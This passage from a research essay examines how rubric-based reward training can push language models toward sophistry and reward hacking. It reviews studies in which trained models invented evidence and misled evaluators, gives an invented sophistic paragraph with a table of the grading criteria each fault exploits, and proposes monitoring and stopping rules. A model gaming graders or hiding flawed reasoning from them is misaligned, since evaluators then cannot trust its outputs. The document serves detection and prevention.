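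After training, evaluators approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In a similar experiment on programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

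Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models weren't given the stories at all. As a result, the model could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this and switched to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design.

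The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, but the study's flawed setup may resemble the grading of philosophy more than the corrected one does. A grader with access to the story can check the answer, so answering correctly is a good way to earn the reward. A grader of philosophy usually has only the argument. Still, a grader's lack of access to the answer may not be enough to cause hacking. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, but accuracy was close to chance and had little room to fall.

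### What drift toward sophistry would look like

In philosophy, the main danger is sophistry, argument that wins approval without giving good support for its conclusion. Here is an invented example of what a model might learn to write:

> We must distinguish direct harm from structural harm. Some will object that one purchase changes nothing. This is an important objection, but it overlooks the structural dimension of consumption. The case against buying factory-farmed chicken is therefore conclusive.

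It is fluent and organized, and it raises the best objection to its thesis. It gives no reason to think that one purchase matters. Each of its faults could exploit a different criterion:

| Fault | Criterion it exploits | Closest behavior that researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Token objection, which the writer raises but never answers | "Raises and answers an objection" | Graders gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion |
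| Idle distinction, which the argument never uses | "Draws relevant distinctions" | Naming an item without analyzing it raised the reward |
| Unearned confidence | "States a clear conclusion" | A model learned to praise its own answers when a planted bias rewarded this |
| Claim too vague to refute | "The reply meets the objection" | Graders credited points that the answer never made |

Only the last column contains observations, all from outside philosophy, so the claim that a model trained on philosophical writing would develop these faults is an inference.

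The vague claim is probably the hardest to catch. A generous grader who knows the subject might read "the structural dimension" as shorthand for the point that shops order chicken in batches. That would be a good reply, but the grader would have supplied it. Asking the grader to quote the sentence that gives the new reason would help, because the passage has no such sentence.

A model could gain even more from vagueness if a developer rewarded it for writing positions that critics fail to refute. Cooper and colleagues' rubric gives lower scores to objections that work on only one reading of an ambiguous position. So a model trained against it could learn to leave every important term ambiguous, as in Pryor's argument about abortion, so that most objections fail on one of the readings.

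Simple checks can expose the other faults. If deleting a distinction leaves the rest of the argument unchanged, the distinction served no purpose. If the conclusion is stated just as confidently after someone removes the best premise, the confidence was probably unjustified.

Some evidence suggests that rubric training can also improve writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training that made medical answers much worse raised appropriateness on writing tasks by 16 points, and two model judges that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The paper doesn't establish why, but it suggests that the writing models may integrate new material instead of tacking it on. In Goel's study, human experts mostly preferred the research plans that a model wrote after rubric training.

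A rubric that lists objections and distinctions for a philosophy essay looks a lot like a medical checklist. Before training, a developer can test whether grading with it is more like grading writing or filling in a checklist. The developer can add a sentence to some essays that names a relevant problem without discussing it, such as "There is also the question of whether chickens are conscious," and delete the reply to the main objection from other copies. If the addition raises the score by more than the deletion lowers it, training will probably produce essays that mention many problems but contain few arguments.

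### Stronger graders, critics and debate

Some evidence supports the objection that these experiments used weak graders and that better ones would not reward such writing. In Mahmoud's medical experiments, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger grader more than halved the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. In science, the fall shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. The newest models are stronger still and rarely reward padding or invented citations.

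But the trained models' answers were still worse overall than the untrained models', largely because the rubrics omitted important faults. A more accurate grader would still miss those faults if it only applied the same rubric. A grader that also gives an overall judgment could detect them, as the one-score version of the medical rubric suggests. For philosophy, the specialized grader trained on expert ratings might help, but nobody has tested whether it stays accurate when another model is trained against it.

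Adversarial critics are a natural idea for philosophy, where people already test arguments by trying to refute them. The nearest evidence comes from *Rubric Armor*, whose attacker looks for holes in the rubric before training, whereas a philosophical critic would look for holes in each essay. But someone has to judge the critic too. Claude Opus 4 accepted a worthless objection to the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, so a weak judge could mark down a good essay because of a bad objection. If developers also trained the critic to win the judge's approval, it could learn to make objections that are persuasive but unsound.

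In a debate, two models argue for opposite sides and a judge decides between them. Each debater has reason to point out when the other side's distinction makes no difference to the argument or its reply has no substance. Wen and colleagues list debate among the methods that might help human evaluators, but say that most research on such methods hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Researchers can check the result against the right answer when the debate is about a story, but not when it is about free will. The best test for a debate about free will would be to plant a flaw in one side's argument and see whether the debate helps the judge find it.

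### A monitoring routine

The training score is nearly useless for deciding when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, it was highest at or very near the end, even when the independent score had peaked long before. A developer who wants to train a model on philosophical writing could do this instead:

1. Before training, set aside some questions and recruit philosophers who haven't seen the rubric or supplied any of the ratings.
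2. Every 20 steps, have a model from a different developer judge new drafts without the rubric, and save a copy of the model in training.
3. Every 50 steps at first, and whenever the independent scores stop rising, have the philosophers compare 50 pairs of texts. One text in each pair is by the current model and the other is by the best earlier version, in random order and without labels.
4. At the same time, plant flaws in some of the current model's drafts and check whether the graders notice.
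5. Stop according to a rule written down in advance, and go back to the best saved version.

The early checks matter because the damage can happen quickly. In one set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. But at ten minutes per text, checking 50 pairs of short critiques takes about 17 hours of reading, and essays take longer.

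Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They compared the probability the model assigned to its answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This measure followed the independent score closely during training, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. It could help decide when to consult philosophers, but nobody has tried it on philosophy.

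The planted flaws should go into the current model's drafts rather than a fixed set of essays. The training grader doesn't change, so it would keep giving the fixed essays much the same marks, but the model's style may get better at hiding mistakes. A person could break one inference in each of 20 drafts and have the grader score both versions. If the broken inference lowered the mark by an average of 12 at the start of training and lowers it by 3 now, the model's drafts have become much better at hiding mistakes from the grader. The philosophers should read some of the broken drafts too, since Wen's evaluators may also have missed mistakes that the model's style hid.

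A simple rule is to stop if the philosophers prefer the earlier version in at least 32 of the 50 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen only about 3% of the time. If philosophers preferred the earlier version 70% of the time, a single check would have about an 86% chance of detecting it, but if they preferred it 60% of the time, the chance would be only about a third.

A second rule can catch these slower declines by stopping training if the newer versions win fewer than half of their pairs over three checks. If the earlier version is truly preferred 60% of the time, 150 pairs would trigger this rule about 99% of the time. The rule would also stop training about half the time when the versions are equally good, but this does little harm because the training was no longer helping.

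The version that wins these comparisons is chosen from several, so some of its lead will be luck. Before relying on that version, the developer should have different philosophers compare it with the untrained model on questions that weren't used to choose it.
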